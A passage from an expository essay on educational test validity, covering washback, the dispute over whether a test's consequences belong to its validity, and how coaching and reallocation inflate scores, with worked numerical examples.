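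The reverse can happen too. Suppose the university gives new students an unannounced typed essay in their first week and uses the marks only to offer places in a course that does help the students who take it. Nobody is misplaced, so the test's effects give Messick no reason to object. But schools don't know about the test, so it has no washback on their teaching and nothing makes it systemically valid there.

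Washback alone is a weaker condition than either. The grammar test has plenty of it if every local school buys the coaching book.

### Messick's objection

In his 1996 paper on washback, Messick argued that good or bad results in schools are poor evidence of a test's quality. Other things that schools do also affect teaching, so teaching can be good despite a poor test or bad despite a good one. An improvement in the skill after schools introduce a test is therefore only circumstantial evidence for the test.

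A test can seem to pass Frederiksen and Collins's check because of an improvement it didn't cause. Suppose a state introduces a multiple-choice grammar test in the same year as an excellent training programme for writing teachers, and three years later average marks on an unannounced essay have risen from 52 to 60. A similar state nearby introduced the same training without the test, and its marks also rose from 52 to 60. The training probably caused the whole improvement in both states.

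Bad luck can also hide the benefits of a good examination. Suppose another state introduces the university's kind of essay examination just before budget cuts force its schools to lay off English teachers. Average marks fall from 52 to 49. In similar schools with the same cuts and no examination, they fall to 45. The examination probably kept marks about four points higher than they would otherwise have been, but anyone who looked only at the state's own results would think it had failed.

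Messick also pointed out that a test may change what teachers teach without changing how they teach it, or change what teachers do without changing what students do. Even when teachers and students both change what they do, the students may not learn more. He concluded that washback bears on validity only if there is evidence that the test caused it.

He proposed that designers make the test as valid as they can, which should make good washback more likely, rather than look for good washback as a sign of validity. He related the reformers' favourite words, "authentic" and "direct", to his two threats to validity. An authentic test should leave out nothing important, which means reducing construct underrepresentation. A direct test should let people show their skill without irrelevant obstacles, which means reducing construct-irrelevant variance. He thought no test could fully achieve either.

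The university can apply this advice to the essay before anyone sits the examination, when there are no effects on schools to study. It can add a second kind of writing so that the examination leaves out less, choose articles that don't favour people who know about traffic, and let candidates type.

The objection is strong against a simple comparison of results before and after a test. It is much weaker against the definition of systemic validity, which already requires the test to *induce* the changes in teaching. If the training programme caused the improvement, the grammar test was never systemically valid, and Frederiksen and Collins could agree with Messick about that case. A rise in skill isn't enough evidence of systemic validity, so they would need the kind of comparison that Ho and Polikoff call for. Classroom visits would also help, because a test that worked through teaching should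 have changed some lessons before skill improved.

Messick's alternative also can't replace a study of effects. An expert could have seen in advance that twelve proofs were a small sample of geometry, but couldn't have known how many teachers would have their classes memorise all twelve. Messick himself had accepted that an omission may become serious only once schools start teaching to the test.

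So the university has reason to follow Messick's advice when it designs the examination and Frederiksen and Collins's advice when it checks the results. After a few years, it could compare schools by giving their students an unexpected writing task. If students whose schools prepare for the examination write no better than the rest, the examination may still be a fair way to decide who needs the composition course, but the university should stop telling schools that preparing for it improves students' writing.

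## The dispute over whether effects belong in validity

In 1997, the journal *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice* carried four short papers on whether a test's consequences belong to its validity. Shepard and Robert Linn argued that they do. Popham and Mehrens argued that they don't, though Popham conceded in his title, *Consequential Validity: Right Concern – Wrong Concept*, that the concern was right. He warned that combining the two ideas would be "septic", as Newton and Shaw (2015) report in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*. The argument has continued, partly because the critics of Messick's position have more than one objection to it.

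### An accurate test can do harm

Suppose a very accurate test for a type of cancer comes into wide use, and many patients who test positive kill themselves. The deaths are a terrible result of testing, but they don't make the test any worse at detecting cancer. This example comes from *Evidence based on Consequences of Testing*, a slide with notes from the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees America's national survey of student achievement. The notes conclude that consequences have no part in validity.

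Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, makes the same point more generally. He separates validation, in which a tester finds out what the scores mean, from justification, in which somebody decides whether to use them for a particular purpose. For example, a state might ask whether its end-of-course biology test measures mastery of the biology curriculum, and also whether students should have to pass it to graduate from high school. Strong evidence on one question can't make up for weak evidence on the other. The test could match the curriculum perfectly even if the graduation rule drove students out of school, and that match wouldn't show that students who fail the test should be denied a diploma.

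The cancer example is convincing, but Messick could accept it. He counted a bad effect against validity only if it came from something the test left out or something irrelevant that it measured, and the suicides came from neither. So the example refutes only the wider view that every harm counts against validity.

Cizek also accepts that effects can sometimes show what is wrong with a score. He retells a case from the psychologist Robert Guion, in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line fixed very close to them. Men, whose arms were longer on average, were too cramped to work quickly, and their higher failure rate showed that arm length was affecting a supposed measure of packing speed. Cizek points out that the women really were faster under those conditions, but he allows that the result exposed a fault in how the testers had specified the construct, which is very close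 to Messick's position.

The remaining disagreement is about how often this happens. Cizek thinks such cases are rare. They may be more common in schools than in hospitals, because a new examination changes how teachers and students behave, while a new medical test doesn't change the tumour it detects. Once teachers and students have changed, the same score may no longer mean what it used to.

*Consequences Validity Evidence*, an article for medical educators, offers another reply. It starts from the principle that clinicians shouldn't perform tests that don't influence decisions, and therefore treats an assessment as an intervention, with benefits and harms of its own. Suppose a hospital system screens 100,000 people with the cancer test, and early treatment saves 40 of them, but 55 others kill themselves after a positive result. A positive result would still indicate cancer, but the claim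 that justified the screening, that it saves lives, would be false.

Shepard also challenged one of Cizek's own examples. Cizek had separated the question of whether the SAT and ACT, the main American college admission tests, measure "high school preparation for success in college" from whether colleges should use them for admission. But success in college is already part of that construct. If students with high scores still needed a remedial writing course, Shepard argued, the test would lack validity for the intended interpretation as well as for the use. The separation seems to work well for biology and for cancer, but it works much less well for constructs such as readiness, aptitude and preparation, which are predictions about what will happen to people later.

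### Validity as a causal fact

A more radical objection is that Messick and his critics have both made validity too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer qualifies because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. On this view, validity belongs to the test after all, and its definition includes neither the effects of using the test nor correlations with other attributes. Borsboom and his colleagues argue that researchers should study how the attribute influences the score.

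Grammar scores may correlate well with writing ability if students tend to learn the two together. But when a student picks *is* to complete "The list of candidates ___ on the desk", her ability to plan an argument may play no part in the choice. If that ability never affects students' answers, the grammar test isn't a valid measure of it, however high the correlation.

Borsboom (2009), in a review of *Educational Measurement (4th ed.)*, complained that the book never defined validity, although the word appeared on every other page. He thought its authors had confused the easy task of defining validity with the harder one of finding out which tests have it. People can define truth as correspondence with the facts without having a method for discovering every truth. To show what goes wrong without a definition, he invented a test score calculated by multiplying a person's year of birth by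 their height and dividing by the square root of the number in their postal code. Somebody might find a use for the score and argue well for it, but calling the score a measurement of an underlying attribute would be far-fetched.

Taken literally, however, the 2004 definition makes this score a valid measure of height. Height exists, and if two people share a birth year and a postal code, the taller one gets the higher score. Borsboom and his colleagues could answer that it is still a very bad measure of height. They wrote that calling a test valid doesn't imply that it is reliable, predicts accurately or is free from bias.

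Shepard objected to this. If scores on an intelligence test depend both on intelligence and on whether people have practised similar questions, she thought any evaluation of the test's validity should address the effect of practice. She read the causal definition as workable only if the attribute explained all the variation in scores. That reading is probably too strict, since the definition doesn't require the attribute to be the only cause. But the looser reading doesn't help schools much, because it would let a publisher call a test valid even if coaching affected scores more than the skill did, as long as the skill had some effect.

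The causal definition also leaves more room for effects than it may appear to. If drilling raises students' grammar scores by ten points but leaves their essays as bad as before, something other than writing ability raised the scores. Researchers who want to know what produces a score can learn from that result, even if their definition of validity doesn't mention consequences. Newton and Shaw make the general point that this follows from logic alone, even under the traditional definition, in which a test is valid if it measures what it is claimed to measure.

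### Where validation can stop

The third complaint is practical, that nobody can finish validating a test if validity covers every effect it has. The Center for Assessment's *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) compares Messick's 1989 chapter to the physicists' search for a "theory of everything", because the chapter combined measurement with social, practical and political concerns. Popham thought educators already found validity hard enough to understand. Mehrens objected that "If validity is everything, then validity is nothing." Cizek added that no one has ever produced the integrated judgment of evidence and consequences that Messick's definition requires, and he took this as a sign that it is impossible to produce.

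Shepard replied that he was looking for a single publication when he should have been looking for programmes of research. She had given examples in 1997, including the work of Messick's 1982 panel on special education and the National Research Council's study of an aptitude test that employment offices used to refer people to jobs. She admitted that few such programmes exist. But she thought that researchers with money for only one or two studies should examine the most important claims about a test, rather than use whatever data they have to hand.

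She identified those claims using Michael Kane's argument-based approach, which is the best answer so far to the objection that validation never ends. In Kane's approach, the interpretive argument sets out the chain of claims that leads from a person's performance to a conclusion or a decision, and the validity argument evaluates the evidence for each claim. Researchers only have to investigate the claims that the proposed use depends on, so a test with modest uses needs less research.

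Suppose a company sells school districts a reading test to give in autumn, winter and spring. It promises that children will read better because teachers can help them earlier. The district's interpretive argument would go something like this:

1. The scores show how well each child reads.
2. The reports show teachers what each child needs to learn next.
3. Teachers understand the reports and change their teaching.
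4. The new teaching makes the children better readers than they would otherwise have been.

Traditional validation would concentrate on the first claim, but the district is paying for the fourth, so someone also has to test whether reading improves. The district could choose 20 of its 40 schools at random to use the company's test for a year. Suppose the average score on that test rises from 50 to 59 in those schools. Children in all 40 schools then take a different reading test that nobody has prepared for, and both groups average 61. The company's test may still measure reading fairly well, but this result is evidence against the claim that using it improves reading. Interviews with teachers might show whether the reports were too vague or nobody had time to act on them.

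The separate test matters because practice with the original test's format can distort its scores. Shepard gives almost the same example, of tests marketed for early intervention during the year, and insists on an outcome measure free of that distortion. The comparison with other schools matters because, as Messick warns, teaching can improve for reasons unrelated to a test. With both, the fourth claim becomes a version of Frederiksen and Collins's systemic validity. People who find systemic validity too ambitious as a definition could accept it here as a check on what the seller said.

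More than a dozen American states have been considering, designing or using "through-year" assessments, which combine several tests during the year into one final result and are usually promoted as a support for teaching as well. In the Center for Assessment's *Face It*, Scott Marion complains that he has not seen the evidence, or even the logical arguments, needed for many of the claims made for them. "If you claim it, you need to evaluate it," he writes. He would examine, among other things, whether teachers can use the results to adjust their teaching and whether they will avoid test preparation that distracts from it.

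The main advantage of Kane's approach is that people must defend only what they claim, but this also lets them save themselves trouble by claiming less. A publisher might say only that its test measures reading, and not mention what schools will do to raise their scores. But if the state that buys the test tells the public that the test will raise standards, the state has made a claim about learning, whatever the publisher says.

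Harmful side effects are harder to deal with, since no one claims them. Shepard thought investigators should use what they already know about a class of tests. For example, researchers have repeatedly found that high-stakes testing leads schools to move teaching time to the tested subjects, so anyone introducing another high-stakes test has reason to check for the same shift. This limits the work, since investigators don't have to look for every conceivable effect, but it gives less protection against kinds of harm that nobody has seen before.

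The approach can also become unmanageable if people take its formal side too seriously. Marion, in the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022), worries that evaluators will give up when they face a network of claims, warrants, backing and qualifiers. He prefers a simpler version in which they make a logical case for what the test is supposed to do and collect evidence for and against it. Borsboom raised a deeper objection, that Kane's method can support any kind of interpretation of a score, whether or not the test measures anything. He is right, and a district that wants to know whether it is measuring reading at all still needs to study how children arrive at their answers. But the district also has to decide whether to renew the contract, and it needs more than a theory of measurement to do that.

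### What the word changes

Much of this dispute is about a label. The three theorists would probably describe the same cases roughly as follows:

| Case | Shepard | Cizek | Borsboom | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate cancer test leads to more deaths than it prevents | Not valid for screening | Sound interpretation, unjustified use | Valid test, bad policy | Stop screening, or change how patients get their results |
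| A science test in difficult English keeps slow readers out of a course | Not valid for placement | Poorly supported interpretation | Possibly valid, but biased | Rewrite the questions |
| An accurate reading test doesn't improve reading as promised | Not valid for improving teaching | Sound interpretation, unjustified use | Valid test, ineffective programme | Stop buying it for that purpose |

A reader couldn't tell from the advice in the last column which theorist had given it. Newton and Shaw similarly find no one who denies that a full evaluation of testing has to include ethical questions. The camps they describe range from "liberals", who would judge the whole policy of using a test as part of validity, to "ultra-conservatives" such as Borsboom.

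Both sides defend their definitions of "valid" by the consequences of using the word. If it refers only to measurement, people may hear that a test is valid and assume they may use it as they like. If it also covers consequences, people may hear that a harmful use is invalid and assume the scores are inaccurate. Both mistakes seem likely. Shepard considers the first more serious because testing experts have spent decades teaching courts, parents and policymakers to rely on the word. She suspects that most people take it to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose, and calls it a "bait-and-switch" to give them a narrower assurance. Her evidence for how people understand the word is thin (she counts search results for phrases like "reliable, valid, and fair"), but a parent whose child has failed a "valid" placement test probably assumes that the placement makes sense.

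Whether anyone gathers evidence about a test's consequences depends on who is responsible for doing so. Test publishers have traditionally been responsible for validity, and some of their representatives objected in 1998 that a wider definition would make publishers answerable for things they couldn't control. Messick feared that if consequences fell outside validity, nobody would feel bound to study them, because he thought the profession treated validity as its one real obligation. Lee Cronbach, Meehl's co-author, was less concerned about the word. He told his colleagues in 1988 that they could leave consequences out of "validation" if they liked, but "you cannot deny the obligation".

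A definition of validity can't settle who should check for a test's consequences. Newton and Shaw point out that even the most liberal definition doesn't assign the work to anyone. Adopting one of the narrowest definitions doesn't excuse anyone from it either, as the NAGB notes show. They deny that consequences have any part in validity but still make it the test developer's duty to check for them. Marion describes developers and users "pointing fingers at each other" over who should do what.

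It would make more sense to divide the work by who made each claim and who can check it. The company selling the reading test can check before the first sale whether its questions are needlessly wordy. It can't see whether a school has cancelled its library hour to make time for practice tests, but the district can. If the company has promised better reading, it should help pay for the comparison between schools, and someone without a stake in the result should probably run it.

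The choice of theory also affects the order of work. Cizek would have testers establish what the scores mean before putting most of their effort into justifying a use, because acting on scores that nobody understands would be reckless. Testers who follow this order risk running out of money before they have justified the use. Shepard would start with the use, because a test designed without one in mind may measure the wrong things. Testers can combine the two approaches by first writing down what they intend to do with the scores, then checking what the scores mean before acting on them.

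Cizek didn't intend his separation of validity from justification to excuse testers from examining consequences. He complained that the most powerful or best-funded groups too often decide how tests are used, and he wanted professional standards for justification as rigorous as those for validation. His list of relevant evidence covers consequences, costs, alternatives to testing and fairness. It is broader than Shepard's in one respect, since she leaves the price of a test out of validity. His proposal therefore moves some of the work from validation to justification without reducing the total, and nobody knows whether testers would take justification as seriously as they take validity. Including consequences in validity hasn't ensured that testers study them either, since Shepard found that investigations often stopped before reaching them.

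### Proposals to retire the word

Newton and Shaw doubt that the profession will ever agree on a precise definition of validity, after nearly a century of trying. They suggest that testers could keep the word as a general term of approval, much as people call a diet or a mind healthy, and use more exact terms when they need them. Alternatively, testers could stop using it. Guion wrote in 2011 that he would be happy to send the word to "the scrapheap", though he admitted that he hadn't yet done so. Bachman and Palmer's 510-page textbook on language assessment has no index entry for validity.

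Retiring the word "validity" would force people to say what they mean. A publisher that could no longer call its reading test "valid" would have to say that the scores are reliable, that they predict next year's grades, or that children who take the test learn more. But schools, courts and professional rules all depend on the word, and a publisher could easily find another vague term of praise. Newton and Shaw once proposed "quality", and later conceded that this had made the problem look trivial.

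### The Standards and the new handbook

The profession's official documents currently support Shepard's position. The 2014 edition of the *Standards* refers to proposed uses in its definition of validity and lists five sources of evidence: the test's content, the processes by which people respond, the internal structure of the scores, their relations with other variables, and the consequences of testing. Cizek would move evidence about consequences to his separate process of justification. The 1999 edition had already made it a basic purpose of validation to find out whether a test brings the specific benefits people expect from it.

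Committees agree on this more than theorists do. Two people involved in the 2014 edition reported that differing views of validity had been a continuing source of tension. Shepard still calls the result a consensus definition because dozens of professional associations and testing companies reviewed it. She says people who depart from it should explain why, but she doesn't claim that it is right for all time.

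In a 2009 review, Borsboom found the fourth edition of *Educational Measurement* so lukewarm about consequences that he thought it safe to "say goodbye" to them as a part of construct validity. But the fifth edition (Cook and Pitoniak, eds., Oxford University Press, 2026) has a chapter called "Validity and Validation" in which, by Scott Marion's account, he and Suzanne Lane argue directly that consequences are central to evaluating a test's validity. Marion had already written in 2022 that it was time "to put this debate about consequences to bed".

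He made that remark after sharing a conference platform with Cizek. Cizek had not changed his mind, but the two agreed that testing programmes need far better validity evaluations than they usually get. Marion also partly accepted Cizek's complaint about integrated judgments. He thought the greatest hindrance in current theory was that neither the *Standards* nor the leading theorists explain how to weigh different kinds of evidence against each other. As a partial remedy, he recommended a "validity scorecard" that the testing company Cognia had used in 2019, which sets out the evidence so far and how well it supports the intended interpretations and uses. Such a scorecard could show a district that its reading test has good evidence of accuracy but none that it improves reading, though the district would still have to decide whether that was a reason to drop the test.

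## When preparing for a test builds skill and when it only raises scores

When a district's reading scores rise, some of the gain may come from better reading and some from familiarity with the test. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) offered a way to separate the two in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*. They thought the usual validation methods were inadequate for gains on tests with serious consequences, so they classified forms of test preparation by their likely effects on what a gain means.

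Their framework treats a test as a set of performance elements. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) defines an element as anything that affects how people do on the test or what others conclude from it. Knowing where commas go is one element, and being good at multiple-choice questions is another. Each element has two weights. Its test weight is how sensitive the score is to it, and its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw from the score.

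Let Δ stand for the change in a student's performance on an element, *t* for the test weight and *w* for the inference weight. Then, adding over all the elements:

- score gain = sum of *t* × Δ
- skill gain = sum of *w* × Δ
- inflation = score gain − skill gain = sum of (*t* − *w*) × Δ

Suppose the university with the grammar test thinks four elements of writing matter equally: grammar, punctuation, organisation and the use of evidence. The test has twenty questions on grammar and twenty on punctuation. A local high school replaces some of its essays with error-spotting drills. After a year, on a 100-point scale, its students are 8 points better at grammar and punctuation and 2 points worse at the other two elements, which they have practised less.

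| Element | Test weight | Inference weight | Change | Added to score | Added to skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | ½ | ¼ | +8 | +4 | +2 |
| Punctuation | ½ | ¼ | +8 | +4 | +2 |
| Organisation | 0 | ¼ | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Use of evidence | 0 | ¼ | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | | +8 | +3 |

The score has risen by 8 points and the skill by 3, so the score is inflated by 5 points. Nobody cheated or learned a trick, and the students' grammar did improve by 8 points. The score misleads only because the university treats it as a measure of writing, and the other half of what the university means by writing got slightly worse.

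The half that a test omits is seldom representative of the subject. The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) gives a similar example, a test that covers three-quarters of eighth-grade mathematics, and adds that the missing quarter would typically be the more advanced thinking and the application of knowledge.

Since the inference weights come from the people who use the scores, the same gain can be inflated for one user and accurate for another. A newspaper hiring proofreaders may care only about grammar and punctuation, and for its purposes the students' skill has risen by the full 8 points. Official curriculum standards don't settle which weights are right. Koretz imagines an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three places long had their own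 standards, but the employer would expect the same mathematics from everyone. So anyone who says that scores are inflated by 5 points needs to say what the scores were supposed to show.

### Better teaching, reallocation, coaching and cheating

Supporters of test-based accountability hope that teachers will spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods. Suppose the teachers at a school do all this and their students improve by 4 points on every element. The score and the skill both rise by 4, so the score is not inflated, even though the test still omits half of writing. A narrow test can measure progress accurately as long as the elements it covers and the ones it omits improve equally.

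The school with the error-spotting drills instead moved time towards the material on the test, which Koretz and colleagues called reallocation. This can be a good thing. If the school had replaced a month of sentence diagrams that nobody values with a month on the use of evidence, its students would write better. Reallocation inflates scores when it takes time from material that has less weight in the score than it has for the people using the score. Taking time from another subject is a separate problem. A school that cancels history to teach more English may be choosing badly, but its English scores don't overstate how good its students are at English.

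Administrators often design pacing guides and practice materials around tested content, according to an article from the AFT, an American teachers' union. A teacher can therefore narrow her course without deciding to, by following her district's plan.

Coaching concentrates on features of the test that don't matter outside it, such as the question format or a quirk of the marking. In the calculation, coaching works on an element with an inference weight of zero. Suppose skill at ruling out options by their wording accounts for a fifth of the grammar score. A course that raises this skill by 30 points and teaches nothing else adds 6 points to the score without improving the students' writing.

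Coaching can also distort what teachers learn about a single topic. Koretz mentions a preparation book for the Massachusetts tests that suggested memorising the most common Pythagorean triples, such as 3:4:5. A student who memorises these can answer the question about a right-angled triangle, and her teacher may conclude that she understands Pythagoras's theorem. By contrast, the drilled students' grammar marks accurately reflected their grammar. The two cases call for different changes to the test. Adding an essay would expose the neglect of organisation, but only less predictable geometry questions would expose the memorised triples. Coaching occasionally makes a score more accurate, as when students spend an hour practising an odd format that had kept them from showing what they know.

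Cheating raises scores without changing any element of performance. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography students answers to a state test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article by a critic of this research, disputes what it calls the "strong" hypothesis that high stakes alone inflate scores, and points to other possible causes such as lax test security. The objection is fair, but Koretz doesn't hold that hypothesis. He thinks inflation also requires a predictable test and teachers who have some awareness of its patterns and a way to exploit them.

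### Small samples that people can predict

Reformers often answer complaints about narrow teaching by calling for "a test worth teaching to". In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz replied that even a test that matches the curriculum well is a small sample from a large subject, like a political poll. A poll of a thousand voters can describe a country fairly well, but not if the candidates learn which thousand the pollsters will call and campaign only among them.

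School tests can be easy to predict. One of New York's eighth-grade mathematics standards covered percentages in contexts such as taxes, discounts and interest. Over five years the state set twelve questions on it, and eleven of them took one of two forms, according to Koretz. Students had to find a percentage of a number, or find it and then add it to or subtract it from that number. Another standard asked seventh-graders to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3.2 × 10⁵. Four of the five questions in four years gave four numbers and asked which was largest. A coach could teach students to answer these without knowing what an exponent is, by telling them to pick the number with the largest raised digit and, if two were tied, the one with the larger number in front.

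Testing a different sample each time, as the university could with the kinds of writing in its essay examination, removes much of the incentive for harmful reallocation. Suppose the test covers two of the four elements each year, chosen by lot after schools have finished preparing. Each element has an even chance of counting for half the score, so its expected test weight is ¼, the same as its inference weight. The drilled students would gain 8 points if grammar and punctuation were drawn, lose 2 if organisation and evidence were drawn, and gain 3 in each of the four mixed cases. Their average gain would be 3 points, the same as their gain in skill. A school that wants the highest expected score now has to care about all four elements equally.

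Individual students pay for this with some luck in the draw, and it does nothing about coaching unless the format varies too.

### What people do when they want the highest score

Two laws predict that scores will become less trustworthy once they matter. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and distort the process it was meant to monitor. Ho and Polikoff treat score inflation as a case of this. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people try to use it for control. Both laws are useful warnings, but they don't identify which tests will go wrong. For example, the Navy's gunnery instructors were also working for higher scores, yet their trainees learned to reassemble guns.

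Holmstrom and Milgrom explain part of the difference with a model of an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them better than others. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measured result, and the worker chooses how to divide her effort. In the version they study most closely, how hard the work is on her depends only on her total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another.

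Suppose a school pays a teacher a bonus for her students' grammar scores but has no good measure of their composition. If she cares only about pay and finds both equally tiring to teach, even a small bonus will lead her to shift her time to grammar, because teaching composition earns her nothing extra. On a fixed wage she has no reason to prefer either, and can divide her time as the school asks. So a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has an excellent measure of one task. More generally, the case for rewarding a task gets weaker as the tasks competing for the worker's time become harder to measure.

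This is a good argument against many bonuses, though it relies on teachers working reasonably hard without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs by how easily the employer can measure the results. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus while another taught composition for a fixed wage, so neither would gain by neglecting half of her job.

A student preparing for a test faces a similar choice. With ten hours to prepare, she could drill on error-spotting questions or write and revise essays. The table shows how each option would affect her result on the university's grammar test, her result on an essay examination, and her writing.

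| Ten hours of | Grammar test | Essay examination | Writing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-spotting drill | +20 | +5 | +2 |
| Writing and revising | +10 | +15 | +15 |

If the university uses the grammar test and she wants the highest score, she will drill. Her score will be 10 points higher than if she had written essays, but her skill will be 13 points lower. Writing essays would also have raised her score, but more slowly, so evidence that real learning raises scores isn't enough to show that a test encourages real learning. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because a scholarship for high scorers makes the extra 10 points more valuable. If the university switches to the essay examination, she will score highest by writing essays.

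*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) proves a general result about such choices. In its model, someone divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. An evaluator sees only the results and scores them with a rule under which a better result never lowers the score. If some mix of other activities takes less effort than the desired activity and does at least as well on every result the evaluator sees, no such rule will make the desired activity worth choosing. Otherwise, the evaluator can induce it with a suitably weighted sum of the results.

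A university that sees only the grammar score can't get students to write essays, because an hour of writing adds 1 point to that score and drill adds the same in half an hour. This is true whether the university sets a pass mark, pays by the point or admits the top hundred.

The university could keep the grammar questions and add the essay. An hour of writing adds 1.5 points to the essay score, which would take three hours of drill. But writing raises the total score more than drill does only if the essay counts for more than half of it. At 40 per cent, an hour of drill adds 1.4 points to the total and an hour of writing adds 1.2. At 70 per cent, drill adds 0.95 and writing adds 1.35.

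Now suppose a coaching company sells a stock essay, and an hour spent memorising it adds 3 points to the essay mark and nothing to the grammar mark. A student who drills grammar for 30 minutes and memorises for 25 can match what an hour of real writing would earn her on both parts of the examination. No weighting of the two parts can make real writing the better way to raise her score, so the university has to change the essay questions to make memorised paragraphs earn less.

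Some real students would write essays for pleasure. Students also don't know these rates, but coaching companies have good reason to find them out on their behalf.

### A good ranking can still reward bad preparation

A test may look excellent in a standard validation study and still encourage the wrong preparation. Suppose three students have writing skills of 40, 55 and 70, and score 50, 65 and 80 on the grammar test without preparing. Each then does ten hours of drill, which raises their scores to 70, 85 and 100 and their skills to 42, 57 and 72. Score and skill are perfectly correlated both before and after the drill. But the drill raised each student's score by 20 points and her skill by only 2, when ten hours of writing would have raised her skill by 15.

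Lindquist, who wanted tests to resemble the situations of interest, also warned in 1951 that continued use of a test would tend to reduce its correlation with the skill people cared about. This can happen if only the middle student drills, because she then scores 85 and ranks above the best writer, who scores 80. But when everyone prepares in the same way, the correlation may not change, and Koretz cites a case in which such correlations stayed stable while scores became severely inflated. He adds that testers usually collect validity evidence before high stakes have changed anyone's behaviour, when there is no inflation to find.

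Whether the wasted preparation matters depends on what the test is for. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System to Pursue Two Objectives*, the economist Derek Neal (2013) discusses the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use to choose among applicants. He thinks the time applicants spend on test-taking strategies probably builds few lasting skills. The scores can still rank applicants well if the more able ones find those strategies no harder to learn than others do, and applicants spend that time only once. A school accountability system is supposed to improve teaching in every class all year, so it defeats its purpose if it leads teachers to spend lessons on such strategies.

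Neal uses the American examination for certified public accountants to show that preparation can be specific to a format. Between 2005 and 2010, the pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40 per cent to over 50 per cent. In 2011 the examiners changed the section's computer format without significantly changing its content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth in one year. Neal's explanation is that preparation companies had gradually perfected their strategies for the old format and had to start again. He may well be right, since accounting courses are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year. But better-prepared candidates may also have hurried to take the old version, and annual pass rates on the other three sections fell by less, even though both their format and content changed.

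### Audit tests

Researchers call a second measure of a skill an audit test if nobody has prepared for it or been rewarded for their score on it, as with the university's unannounced essay. Koretz reasons that a test samples a subject, so if a score supports a conclusion about the whole subject, a gain on one sample should show up to a reasonable degree on another.

The inflation an audit test measures depends on how the test weights each element. Suppose the university sets the drilled students, whose scores rose by 8 points, an unannounced task with a quarter of the marks for each of the four elements. Their average rises by 3, so the other 5 points are inflation. If the task had covered only organisation and evidence, their average would have fallen by 2 and inflation would have looked like 10 points. If the university had used another set of multiple-choice questions on grammar and punctuation,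 their average would have risen by 8 and it would have found no inflation. So a good audit test has to match what users care about and avoid the features that people have learned to exploit.

Researchers rarely have a second test that perfectly matches the first. They often compare American state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the national survey of achievement, and usually find that scores rise faster on the state tests. Ho and Polikoff list causes other than test preparation that can produce this difference. Weaker students might start skipping the state test but still take the survey, or students might begin to try harder on the state test only.

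A constant difference between the tests does not bias the comparison, because it compares changes in scores. If boredom always lowers students' audit scores by 4 points, it lowers them both before and after, and the gain is unaffected. But if a new graduation rule makes students concentrate on the state test for the first time, and that alone adds 3 points, then 3 points of the apparent inflation come from effort rather than from drills or tricks. A small gap between the two gains is therefore weak evidence of inflation, but a large gap on tests meant to support the same conclusion is harder to explain without it.

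### One test for incentives and another for progress

Audit tests detect score inflation after it has happened. Neal wants to prevent it by using two separate testing systems, because he thinks the features that make scores comparable from year to year also make coaching effective.

Neal's argument starts from the difficulty of measuring progress. If a test shared no questions with earlier ones, and nobody had tried the questions out on other students, a higher average could mean better students or easier questions. Testers solve this by repeating some questions or trying questions out in advance. According to Neal, a year's test often contains a fifth or more of the previous year's questions, chosen to represent the whole test. Testers also favour styles of question that have worked well in trials, so last year's test is a very good guide for anyone coaching students for this year's.

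Coaching can also inflate scores through the questions that testers repeat from year to year to measure change. Suppose students got 60 per cent of these questions right last year and 70 per cent this year, entirely because of coaching. The testers assume the questions are as hard as ever, so they conclude that the students have improved and report higher scores. Koretz points out that keeping the repeated questions secret won't prevent this if they resemble questions that students have practised.

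Neal proposed using two tests. One would stay much the same each year and measure students' progress, with no consequences for teachers. The other would be used for teachers' incentives. Its questions and formats would change every year, so teachers could not easily coach for it, though its scores could not be compared across years. He and Gadi Barlevy had shown that an incentive scheme needs only a ranking. For example, an education authority could compare each of a teacher's 25 students with 20 students elsewhere who started the year at the same level. If her students came out ahead in 300 of the 500 comparisons, she would get a rating of 0.6. Every win for one teacher is a loss for another, so these ratings can't show whether the whole state has improved, but the first test can.

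Neal compares the second test to the exams some university teachers already write. They know that last year's exam is on a student website, so they write new questions in new formats and grade on a curve. He is less confident about a proposal by the economist Eric Hanushek, who would draw each test at random from a bank of questions so large that teaching to the test would be the same as teaching the subject. If the question writers follow strict guidelines to keep the questions comparable, Neal expects coaches to work out the guidelines.

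Koretz calls the two-test idea intriguing but raises several objections. Parents would expect the two tests to cover much the same material, and the more similar the tests are, the less separating them achieves. Testing time would roughly double. Students might not try on a test that counts only for their teachers. The test of progress might also create pressure, because teachers can feel pushed to raise scores even when no rewards or penalties are attached. The first study to measure score inflation took place in a district without such rewards or penalties. These are serious problems, but the last one affects any audit test whose results become public, so it isn't a reason to prefer a single test.

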